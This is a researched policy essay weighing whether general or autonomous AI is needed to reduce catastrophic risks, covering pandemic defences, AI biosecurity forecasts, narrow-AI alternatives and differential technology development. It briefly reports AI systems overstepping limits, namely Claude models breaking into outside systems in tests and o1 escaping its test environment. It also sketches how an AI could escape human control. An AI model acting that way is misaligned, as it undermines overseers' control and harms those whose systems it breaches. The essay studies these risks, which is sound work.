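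According to Esvelt, each dose of 1 to 2 millijoules of light per square centimetre kills about 90% of the pathogens in air or on surfaces. An American body of industrial hygienists allows skin a daily dose of 478 millijoules per square centimetre. Spread over an eight-hour day, that is about 1 millijoule per minute, so if the air gets the same dose as the people, 90% of the live pathogens in it die every minute or two. An international body sets the limit at 23, at which the same reduction takes 20 to 40 minutes. The value of the lamps therefore depends heavily on which limit is right. Hairless mice showed no harm after 66 weeks of exposure, but there were few such studies, and the international body wanted more before raising its limit.

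Two people talking face to face breathe each other's air within about a second. Even at the higher limit, the light would kill only 2% to 4% of the pathogens in that time, so Esvelt doubts that current lamps alone could contain a new disease as contagious as measles. He hopes for lights that brighten briefly when people speak or cough, but to compete, these would need LEDs at least 50 times more efficient than today's.

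Air cleaning can help end an outbreak even if it is imperfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If lamps prevent half of those infections, and ventilation and masks prevent 40% of the rest, each case leads to 0.9 new ones on average (3 × 0.5 × 0.6), and the outbreak shrinks. If each person would have infected 15 others, which is typical of measles, each case still leads to 4.5 new ones with the same measures, and the outbreak keeps growing.

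In 2022, far-ultraviolet lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square metres, or $1,000 to $2,000 per person in an office with ten people in that space. Common infections cost American employers about $2,000 per worker in 2017, so at those prices the lamps would have to prevent at least half of those losses to pay for themselves. Cheaper LEDs would lower that threshold, and employers might then install a pandemic defence just to reduce sick leave.

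The main gap is the lack of evidence that cleaner air reduces disease. The lamps kill germs, but when Esvelt wrote, nobody had tested how well they stop people from infecting each other. He proposed installing them at many sites, switching on a random half, and testing the occupants for a year. Four years later, hospitals are still at an early stage with the older overhead lamps. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026), a press release from a Canadian infection-control coalition, announces pilots in Winnipeg and British Columbia to find out whether such lamps reduce respiratory illness. The US government is putting $150 million into clean-air technology, according to SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026). That is small compared with the roughly $300 billion that common infections cost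 the United States each year.

### Respirators for the people who keep things running

Some people have to go to work even during the deadliest pandemic. Esvelt estimates that healthcare, food, water, energy, policing and critical manufacturing employ just over 10% of Americans. He wants each of these workers to have a powered respirator, in which a battery-driven pump pushes filtered air into a mask.

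He uses measles to estimate how good the equipment would have to be. A patient might give off 100 infectious units a minute, which linger for 100 minutes, so someone sharing a small room could be exposed to 10,000 units. A powered respirator in perfect condition would block more than 99.9% of them, letting through between one and six. Even one unit may be enough to infect somebody, so he suggests adding ultraviolet light inside the device. The wearer must also be able to take it off without touching a contaminated surface, and to drink without removing it.

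In 2022 no respirator on the market did all of this cheaply, although Esvelt thought one could be made without any fundamental advance. Many filters gradually lose their electrical charge and clog, which is a problem in a long emergency. CIDRAP's *Washable, light-chargeable air filter shows promise for masks and air purifiers* describes a possible solution that is still in development.

Esvelt put the cost of stockpiling respirators for a seventh of the population at less than $300 per person. The United States would pay about $15 billion if he meant per worker, or about $100 billion if he meant per resident. A rich country could afford either as a one-off purchase, but poor countries would need help. Everyone without a respirator would have to avoid other people, perhaps for months, and some workers might not trust the equipment enough to turn up for work.

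### Faster vaccines

Governments have counted mostly on medicine. The American pandemic plan that Esvelt discusses allotted more than two thirds of its money to biomedicine. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a new virus, and the G7 countries want one ready within 100 days, compared with about eleven months for covid.

A vaccine within 100 days would have saved many lives in 2020, but that may still be too slow. A hundred days after scientists first sequenced the omicron variant of covid, it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. Vaccine makers may also fail entirely against some viruses, as they have for decades with HIV. Esvelt supports building more vaccine factories and planning trials that could start as soon as an outbreak does, but he would not rely on these measures. A 100-day vaccine would be more useful if the other defences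 slowed the outbreak.

He concludes that his whole programme could make countries "virtually immune" to biological catastrophe. That seems too confident for a plan whose central items were an untested lamp and a respirator nobody had built. The plan is better seen as a set of cheap bets, several of which would also help against ordinary flu.

### What AI does to the risk

The best evidence on whether targeted measures are enough is a 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how various advances in AI and various safeguards would change their answers. The table shows the median expert's forecasts and what each would mean if it held for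 ten years.

| Scenario | Risk per year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No particular assumption about AI | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with AI safeguards and mandatory DNA screening | 0.4% | 3.9% |

Most participants expected AI to reach the level in the second row only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. A model that does well on a test may not help a novice succeed in a laboratory. The figures are also rough, since the third scenario sounds more dangerous than the second but has a slightly lower forecast. Still, the experts evidently thought general models could raise the risk several times over.

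The forecasters also thought that two fairly ordinary policies would remove most of the risk AI adds. In the last two rows, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 added percentage points, or about 89%. Neither policy requires more advanced AI. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study, the forecasters were assuming that developers would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against misuse, and that the major economies would make DNA companies screen both customers and orders. The new American policy does much less than that, and some developers still publish capable models that anyone can download.

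The safeguards also do not reduce the original 0.3%. To reduce that, countries would need the other defences, which the survey did not cover. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people falls far short of extinction, so these figures are better evidence about terrible outbreaks than about existential risk.

### Narrow AI on both sides

Narrow AI has already exposed a weakness in DNA screening and helped repair it. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), a *Science* study led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, tested whether screening software could recognise toxic proteins that AI design tools had altered. Thousands got through. The researchers worked with screening companies on a fix, and in a second trial the updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec. The other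 3% may not matter much, because all the designs were computer predictions and nobody knows whether the proteins would work.

The same kind of tool can help scientists design proteins for vaccines and treatments. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) found steady but incremental progress in these systems by spring 2026. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes a central screening system that would use AI to predict how an ordered sequence might affect human cells before anyone makes it. This is a specialised task, and it might catch dangerous sequences that are not on any list.

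### What general AI might add

Far-ultraviolet lamps show why someone might want general AI anyway. They are probably safe and useful, but the studies that would settle this have not been done, even after years. A system that could do skilled research in any field might design better LEDs and respirators, plan the trials and analyse the results. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models* adds that far more people work on biosecurity than on bioterrorism, so a tool that helps everyone could help defenders more. Much of the work on lamps and sewage monitoring would also be useless to an attacker.

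The headcount is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single attacker could do enormous harm while defenders have to protect everybody. Existing models can also help with much of this research, so better ones may speed it up only modestly. Greater intelligence cannot shorten a 66-week mouse study to a day, and the trial Esvelt proposed would have to track ordinary coughs and colds for a year.

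Defenders can also point out that institutions act late. The White House issued its screening policy 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. But biologists had been recommending compulsory screening for years, so officials were not waiting for better advice. General AI could make slow institutions a bigger problem. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in 2026, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk of catastrophe because it gives governments and society less time to adapt.

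Clean air, respirators and sequencing can help against airborne pathogens that nobody has seen before. Unknown threats seem to favour general AI more than known ones do, since nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a disease that does not exist yet. But a filter removes particles whatever virus they carry, and sequencing can detect an outbreak before anyone has named the disease. These defences would do much less against a disease that spreads through sex or insect bites, or one that attacks crops, and mirror bacteria could be harder still to keep out.

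Any benefit from general AI has to be weighed against the dangerous knowledge it spreads. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI, cheaper DNA and automated laboratories are opening up capabilities that only state programmes used to have. On the median expert's figures, a general AI that raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.25% would have to prevent 76% of the resulting epidemics to bring the risk back to 0.3%. With the safeguards in place, it would have to prevent 25%. Defensive research might prevent 25%, but preventing 76% would be very hard.

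That comparison makes the alternatives look slightly better than they are, because people would still have the existing models if development stopped. Screening, clean air and respirators are therefore worth paying for whether or not anyone builds more capable systems.

General AI could most clearly add to these defences by helping people who are already infected. If a virus spread silently like HIV and reached millions before anyone noticed, lamps and masks could protect everyone else but would not cure those millions. General AI might find a treatment where decades of human work have not, though specialised biological tools might do so first. General AI might also shorten the time between designing a vaccine and giving it to everyone, most of which goes on testing, manufacturing and distribution. To save much of that time, it would have to run factories, or predict side effects so reliably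 that regulators could safely skip some of the trials. Skipping trials would mean trusting a new kind of AI with the health of whole populations during an emergency.

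## Can narrow or less autonomous AI deliver the same reductions?

Finding a cure for a silently spreading virus, or helping rival governments understand each other, might well require better AI than we have. It is less obvious that either task requires a system that can do nearly everything, acts on its own and outperforms the best people at cognitive tasks. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls these properties generality, autonomy and intelligence, and argues that developers could limit each one separately. If a less dangerous combination would protect people nearly as well, a system with high levels of all three would fail the necessity test.

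### Why the combination is dangerous

Aguirre's examples of relatively harmless systems mostly have only one of these properties. A program that bids in auctions acts on its own but can only bid. A small language model can discuss almost anything, though not very well. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but could only play Go. Systems with two properties are more useful and riskier, and Aguirre thinks they need careful management. He would not allow anyone to build a system with high levels of all three until people know how to control it.

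To escape human control, a system would have to recognise that people might stop it, work out how to prevent that, and carry out the plan. A Go program has no information about people or off switches, however well it plays. A weak general assistant might form a plan but would probably fail to carry it out. A highly intelligent system that only answers questions would need somebody to act on its answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly different list of requirements, namely intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals, and argues that removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

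Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes Claude models breaking into real outside systems during tests, which is some evidence that autonomy adds risk.

In practice, it is hard to increase one property without increasing the others. Aguirre admits that it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous. Narrow tasks can also require broad knowledge. Driving is nominally one task, but a self-driving car must understand a lot about the world to be reliable enough for public roads.

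### Specialised systems

The simplest alternative is to build a separate system for each job. This can take little computation. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4. He proposes a legal cap on the computation used to build any AI model, initially set at 10²⁷ operations, which was more than anyone had used by March 2025. A system like AlphaFold would be far below the cap.

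Aguirre also suggests a compromise between narrow and general systems. A developer could use half its computing budget for general training and the other half for training on a small range of tasks. The resulting system might be superhuman at those tasks, with roughly human general knowledge to fall back on in unusual situations.

At least one large developer has described a similar aim. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed superhuman systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, with limits on their autonomy. But medicine is a broad field, and a system that mastered all of it would know a great deal about pathogens.

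### Many services instead of one agent

In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Eric Drexler (2019) doubts that broad capability has to come from a single system. He notes that AI research and development is a collection of tasks, and that AI improves faster as developers automate them. Eventually, developers could produce a service for almost any job that people want done, including developing new services. The services would be general as a collection, although each would do one bounded job.

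Suppose scientists wanted a treatment for a new pandemic virus. One AI service could search for promising molecules, another could predict side effects, and a third could design a trial. The scientists would decide what to pass from one service to the next. None of the services would have the goal of ending the pandemic, so none would have a reason to stop people from interfering.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a system with a narrow task can have broad knowledge. A translation service might need to know a lot about the world to translate well, but it would use that knowledge only for translating. He also argues that training an AI adviser to produce good results rewards it for manipulating its clients into choosing the options it favours. Developers could instead train it to predict what would happen if a client took a given action, which gives it no such incentive.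 He concedes that competition might still favour AI that tells people what they want to hear.

Drexler also concedes that these services could empower bad actors and make it easier to build dangerous agents. More research is needed on when a large collection of services might start to behave like an agent.

Drexler's proposal has been a fairly accurate forecast. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services. Drexler still maintains, in his recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that people can steer superintelligent-level capabilities through structured workflows without autonomous agents. But developers have built autonomous agents, and customers buy them.

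### An AI that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build AI that is general and intelligent but has no goals. The Scientist AI that he and his colleagues propose has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the data, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data well. The other uses those theories to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. If a theory with a weight of 70% gives a drug a 90% chance of working, and a rival theory with a weight of 30% gives it a 10% chance, the system estimates a 66% chance that the drug works. Averaging across theories should make the system less likely to be confidently wrong.

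Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, much of it by people pursuing goals and some of it by people who are lying. The training data for Scientist AI would mostly record who wrote what, and the system would have to estimate whether each claim was true. Its developers would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer, so training should not teach it to influence events. It would also keep no memory between questions.

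Such a system could still help direct research. It could estimate which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, and human scientists could run that experiment and add the result to the data.

Scientist AI could also check its own answers for danger. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025 to build the system, gives an example in *The Case for Scientist AI*. A user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin, and the system privately estimates a 55% chance that they would. It then estimates that releasing this figure has a 30% chance of causing harm, compares that with the risk if it gives no answer, and refuses.

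#### Could it turn out to be dangerous anyway?

Training might produce a dangerous system by accident. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to put a limit on the probability of this. They sort all the systems that training could produce into bands according to how well they score on the training objective. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous systems in any band before training starts, and let *C* be the most by which training could multiply that share. Then

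*probability of a dangerous system ≤ C × R*

For example, if at most one system in a billion is dangerous in each band, and training makes such systems at most 1,000 times more common, the probability that a trained system is dangerous is at most one in a million.

They expect *R* to be tiny because a major catastrophe would require many errors that fit together, each causing the safety check to miss a danger, and random errors would rarely do that. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful outcomes. Both arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The proof also does not cover misuse, agents that people build around the predictor, or dangers that the training data does not reveal. The method for turning ordinary writing into suitable training data exists only as a list of requirements.

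In July, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero had about 40 staff and had not settled on a final product. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker Nvidia. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, and they will first be used to block harmful actions by other companies' AI. So nobody can yet say whether Scientist AI would match the leading models, and at first it will supervise agents instead of replacing them.

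If it works as planned, it will be general AI, because it will answer questions on any subject at least as well as skilled people. The protection that defenders hope for might then depend on general AI but not on autonomous AI.

### Why agents might do better

A tool AI gives people information and lets them decide what to do, while an agent AI acts. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the best-known case against relying on tool AIs, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools because they are more useful and learn better.

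Agents are more useful partly because people are slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double its speed. People also make mistakes. In chess contests where each side combined a human player with a program, humans once contributed a lot by choosing between the moves programs suggested. From about 2007, more and more games were decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

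Human supervision matters less to the total time when other steps are slow. If a vaccine takes 100 days, with 80 spent on trials and manufacturing, 15 on computation and 5 on human decisions about the AI's advice, removing the humans saves at most five days. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) similarly contrasts mathematics, where computers can easily check a candidate solution, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Human supervision is a much bigger disadvantage in defending computer networks, because an attack may be over before anyone has read the warning. But a narrow system could have the authority to disconnect a computer and do nothing else.

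Gwern's more fundamental argument is that an agent can learn better because it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. Statisticians have long known that such choices help. A trial that researchers adjust as results come in can often reach its conclusion with a fraction of the usual number of subjects. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

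Scientist AI might keep some of this advantage, since it could also pick the most informative experiments, but probably not all of it. Zitnik thinks AI-driven biomedical research needs systems that can reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed results. That sounds more like an agent than a system with no memory between questions. But Zitnik would let scientists choose which experiments to pursue.

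An agent does seem able to do whatever a tool can, but that doesn't show how much better the agent would be. Whether the agent is necessary depends on how much better it is and how much risk it adds. Gwern's argument gives more support to the prediction that companies and armies will choose agents than to the view that they should.

### Turning a tool into an agent

A more serious problem with tools is that people may be able to turn them into agents with little effort. Bengio and colleagues explain that a simple program could query Scientist AI for what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of the system to block dangerous questions and answers, but they accept that technical measures alone can't solve the problem.

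The tool might even recommend being turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be far more effective than anything else its owner has, so the best plan may well be to let it act.

Developers might also end up with agents without anyone deliberately turning a non-agentic system into one. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This objection applies mainly to current training methods. Bengio and colleagues want a different kind of training for this reason.

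*LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that models that are good at planning could make future agents far more dangerous. It suggests that holding back planning tools and speeding up agents might therefore be better, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. That policy would make sense if dangerous agents were inevitable but would be reckless otherwise.

The risk from a tool should therefore include the chance that someone converts it into an autonomous system. Suppose, with invented figures, that an autonomous general system would avert 6 percentage points of existential risk and add 3, while a version that only answers questions would avert 5 and add 0.3. Suppose also that converting the tool would bring all the danger of the autonomous system and none of its extra protection. If the chance of conversion is *p*, the tool adds 0.3 + 2.7*p* points of risk, or about 1.1 points when that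 chance is 30%. The autonomous system would then provide 1 extra point of protection for 1.9 extra points of risk, so it would be unnecessary. It would become necessary only if the chance of conversion were above about 63%, and giving extra weight to the harm that developers impose would raise that threshold.

The chance of conversion depends a lot on who controls the tool. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Once it publishes the model, anyone can remove the safeguards. Aguirre thinks powerful tools would need strong restrictions on public release.

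### Narrow tools can be dangerous too

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that the first AI disasters may come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre at everything else. An expert who wanted to create a new bioweapon would need only a model with strong biology skills. Aguirre agrees that an expert virology system should face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and takes no actions.

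The risk of misuse does not show that general AI is safer, because a general system with the same biological skills would be dangerous in the same way. But a narrow tool may be at a disadvantage, since a general model can often detect that a request sounds like an attempt to build a weapon, while a program that designs proteins cannot detect its user's intent. Narrowness does much less to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control, so developers of biological tools would still have to control who used them.

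### When a problem needs breadth

Some dangers span several fields, such as the misjudgements between governments that Sarah Kreps hopes general AI could prevent. Aguirre thinks AI could also help groups escape situations that are bad for nearly everyone but too risky for anyone to leave first. It could model each side's incentives, look for a deal and help the parties trust each other to keep it. It might also act as a neutral mediator.

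A narrow system probably wouldn't be good at mediating disputes or helping hostile groups understand each other. However, this work requires little autonomy, and it may not even require more advanced AI. Aguirre thought in 2025 that existing models could already do it, but he did not expect the market to produce the necessary tools by itself.

Unforeseen risks are a better reason to want broad AI, because a narrow system can't be trained for a danger nobody has identified. Here too, the AI could advise people without acting itself, unless the danger moved too fast for them to respond.

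### What specialised and general systems have achieved

Weather forecasting shows how good a specialised system can be. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026), Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), Michael Lowry found that the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the center's official ones. Specialised systems suit forecasting because they can learn from decades of past weather, and each forecast can soon be checked against what happened.

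Open-ended research offers fewer examples to learn from, and general systems have had some success there. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. No specialised model existed for that exact task, and the agents could follow up whatever looked interesting.

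Other scientists questioned who deserved the credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) notes a broader complaint that AI companies present their systems as discoverers when scientific knowledge comes from collaboration and a growing set of tools.

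If Mestre is right about the overlap, a human team had already reached much the same result without 950 agents. The agents may still have been much faster, but the finding would be poor evidence that such discoveries require autonomy. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes did, so the slow laboratory work still lay ahead. Across the field, according to Zitnik's review, laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but examples of AI going from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis are still often anecdotal.

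These cases suggest that specialist systems do well when people can define the task and score the answers, and that general systems help more when part of the job is working out where to look. None of the cases compares the two kinds of system on the same problem.

In the table below, "exists" means people already use or have tested a narrow tool for the task. "Plausible" means the task seems specific enough for one, and "lacking" means the task seems to need knowledge from many fields.

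| Protection wanted | Narrow tool | What broader or more autonomous AI might add |
|---|---|---|
| Storm warnings | Exists | Little |
| Predicting protein structures for vaccines and drugs | Exists | Planning the rest of the research |
| Screening DNA orders | Exists for known toxins and altered versions; plausible for unfamiliar sequences | Judging what a customer intends |
| Finding treatments for a new disease | Plausible | Combining evidence from many fields; choosing experiments faster |
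| Checking arms treaties from satellite images | Plausible | Little, since inspectors would still need access to closed sites |
| Telling false alarms from nuclear attacks | Plausible, but very hard to test | Political context, which is just as hard to test |
| Stopping fast attacks on computer networks | Plausible, with some autonomy | Handling unfamiliar kinds of attack |
| Predicting a rival's reactions or mediating a dispute | Lacking | Breadth, with little need for autonomy |
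| Responding to unforeseen dangers | Lacking | Breadth, and autonomy if people could not react in time |

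## Can protective technologies be developed before dangerous ones?

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protection is ready first. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought governments probably couldn't stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential. A ban that is occasionally broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a self-replicating machine that could wreck the biosphere after a single breach. But he thought governments might still influence the order in which technologies arrive. In biology, for example, he wanted them to speed up vaccines, protective equipment and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

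In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned this idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. A safety technology changes the dangerous technology itself, like an electronic lock that stops anyone firing a nuclear weapon without a code. A defensive technology limits the harm without changing the dangerous technology, like an air filter that removes an engineered virus. A substitute provides much the same benefits with less risk, like solar power in place of coal. In the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), they renamed the principle and suggested that it might sometimes be right to halt a dangerous technology, not just delay it.

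The kind of protection matters for the necessity test. Better safety technology for general AI would make it easier to justify by lowering the risk it adds. Better defences against pandemics, or good substitutes such as narrow AI, would reduce the need for general AI and so make it harder to justify.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more political version of the strategy in his essay *My techno-optimism*. According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his version d/acc, which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier than attack, without giving more power to a central authority, which may itself be the source of the danger.

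*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) describes an imagined pandemic in 2042. Air filters already slow the virus down, and pocket testers beep when it is in the room. With these in place, the outbreak ends within two months if about 60% of people follow the basic advice on masks and staying at home. AI has only a small part in this story, as a personal assistant that recommends restaurants with clean air.

His list of progress by January 2025 includes open-source vaccines, growing interest in indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to misleading posts. Community Notes is older than his essay, so the list is better evidence that such projects can work than that his movement produced them. In 2024, the start-up investor Entrepreneur First ran a programme for companies building defensive technology, with $250,000 of investment. But Owocki still thought d/acc had a funding problem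 when he wrote *The d/acc Ecosystem* in April 2026. He wanted a better way to identify the projects that actually reduce harm and direct money to them.

*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) observes that Buterin left open who would pay for protection that isn't profitable. Employers might buy germ-killing lamps to reduce sick leave, but nobody earns much from preventing a pandemic.

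Buterin's critics in AI safety instead worried that general AI might be only three years away. If so, they argued, there would not be time to build all these defences, and governments would also have to slow down the dangerous technologies. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his first essay. His preferred response is to make people legally liable for harm that AI causes, including the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If that isn't enough, he would give international bodies the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

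### AI tools for understanding, coordination and particular risks

AI itself could supply some of the protection. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but they want people to build certain AI applications sooner than the market would.

Some of these applications would help people understand what is coming. A forecasting system with a good enough record could warn governments of a new danger, and might persuade rivals to agree on what to expect. Other tools would help people coordinate. For example, an AI arms inspector could report whether a country was complying with a treaty without revealing the country's military secrets. A third group would address particular risks by screening DNA orders, protecting AI models from theft, or automating research on AI safety.

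Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt doubt that anyone could bring a protective tool forward by decades, because companies would build most valuable applications fairly soon anyway. They think it may be possible to get tools that companies neglect many months or even years sooner. A funder that wants better AI negotiators could collect examples of negotiations to train them on, and pay for a test that scores their performance, since developers tend to improve what they can measure. It could also fund software that gets better results from an existing model, or persuade an AI company to spend more computing power on the problem. Diplomats would also need to trust the tool, or they might not use it until long after it worked.

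A few months could determine whether a protective technology arrives before the danger it addresses. Suppose AI that helps novices make a pandemic virus arrives in month 24, and a good screening system is due in month 27. Speeding up the screening system by four months would have it ready in month 23, a month before the AI.

The benefit of getting a protective technology earlier depends on the danger. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity survey expected DNA screening and AI safeguards to cut the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, so having them three months earlier would avert only about 0.2 points of risk. But if the danger were an AI that could permanently escape human control, a safety method that arrived a month late might be useless.

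Some of the tools could do harm. For example, a small group might use coordination tools to take and keep power. The plan also assumes that the underlying models keep improving, so it isn't clearly an alternative to general AI. However, models have improved a great deal since March 2025, and funders could probably build many of these tools on existing models.

### Should superintelligence come first?

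Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence in 2002 and concluded that it would be good to have it early. His main example of a later danger was advanced nanotechnology, which might allow people to build tiny machines that copy themselves and spread. Superintelligence could help design defences against such machines, but nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, so if both are coming, it may be better for superintelligence to come first. He returned to this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

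Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence carries a 10% existential risk and nanotechnology 5%, and that a superintelligence that goes well would remove 90% of the risk from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity faces both risks in full, for a total of 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.9). If superintelligence comes first and goes well, the nanotechnology risk falls to 0.5%, so the total is about 10.5% (1 − 0.9 × 0.995).

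The next table changes some of the assumptions. "Defences" are protective technologies that people develop without superintelligence, and they remove half the risk from nanotechnology.

| Order of arrival | Risk from superintelligence | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, nanotechnology | 10% | 10.5% |
| Nanotechnology, superintelligence | 10% | 14.5% |
| Defences, nanotechnology, superintelligence | 10% | 12.3% |
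| Defences, nanotechnology, safer superintelligence | 5% | 7.4% |
| Defences, nanotechnology, no superintelligence | – | 2.5% |

Defences make it less dangerous to wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. They don't reverse Bostrom's preferred order by themselves, because humanity still has to survive superintelligence later. Without defences, waiting is better only if it cuts the risk from superintelligence to below about 5.7%. If the defences are available whether or not humanity waits, cutting that risk to below about 7.9% is enough.

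The last row shows that the argument about order rests on a bigger assumption, that somebody will build superintelligence, so it can't show that superintelligence is necessary. Bostrom wrote that the dangers of superintelligence are ones "we will have to face at some point no matter what". If that is true, the 10% risk is unavoidable unless people make superintelligence safer, and the only sensible question is when to face it. If humanity could do without superintelligence, building it would roughly quadruple the total risk on these figures.

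The argument also requires superintelligence to be reasonably safe. The philosopher Anders Sandberg puts "safe" in brackets before "superintelligent AI" when he describes the argument in a book chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, though nearly all of the argument depends on that word. He adds that even superintelligence might be unable to handle some risks, and that its existence might create new ones.

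Nanotechnology might also arrive soon after superintelligence, because superintelligence would speed up research on it. Bostrom expected this to help by shortening the dangerous period between the first self-copying machines and adequate defences. But MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up fields that rely on reasoning or simulation much more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. If a weapon needs only a design but the remedy needs clinical trials, faster research could lengthen the dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that some protections, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before AI takes off.

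### Can anyone steer the order?

Technologies often arrive in an order that nobody chose. Sandberg sees no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas. But people have also changed the order deliberately. Solar power was once far too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and companies kept investing in it, and the price of a panel fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. Cryptographers are trying to replace current encryption before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break it.

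It can be easier to speed up a good technology than to stop a bad one, because a good project needs only one willing funder. If ten funders decide independently and each has a 15% chance of backing a project, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will. The same arithmetic applies to ten laboratories that might each decide to build something dangerous.

Steering also requires people to predict how others will use a technology, and such predictions have often been badly wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors allowed Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber.

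A technology's dangers are easier to predict when they come from its defining feature. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be extremely destructive long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Prediction is much harder for general-purpose technologies, which have many indirect effects, and Sandberg thinks developing protective technologies first is less likely to work for them. General AI may be the hardest case. A funder can be fairly confident that an air filter will do more good than harm, but cannot say the same about a system that can help with nearly any task.

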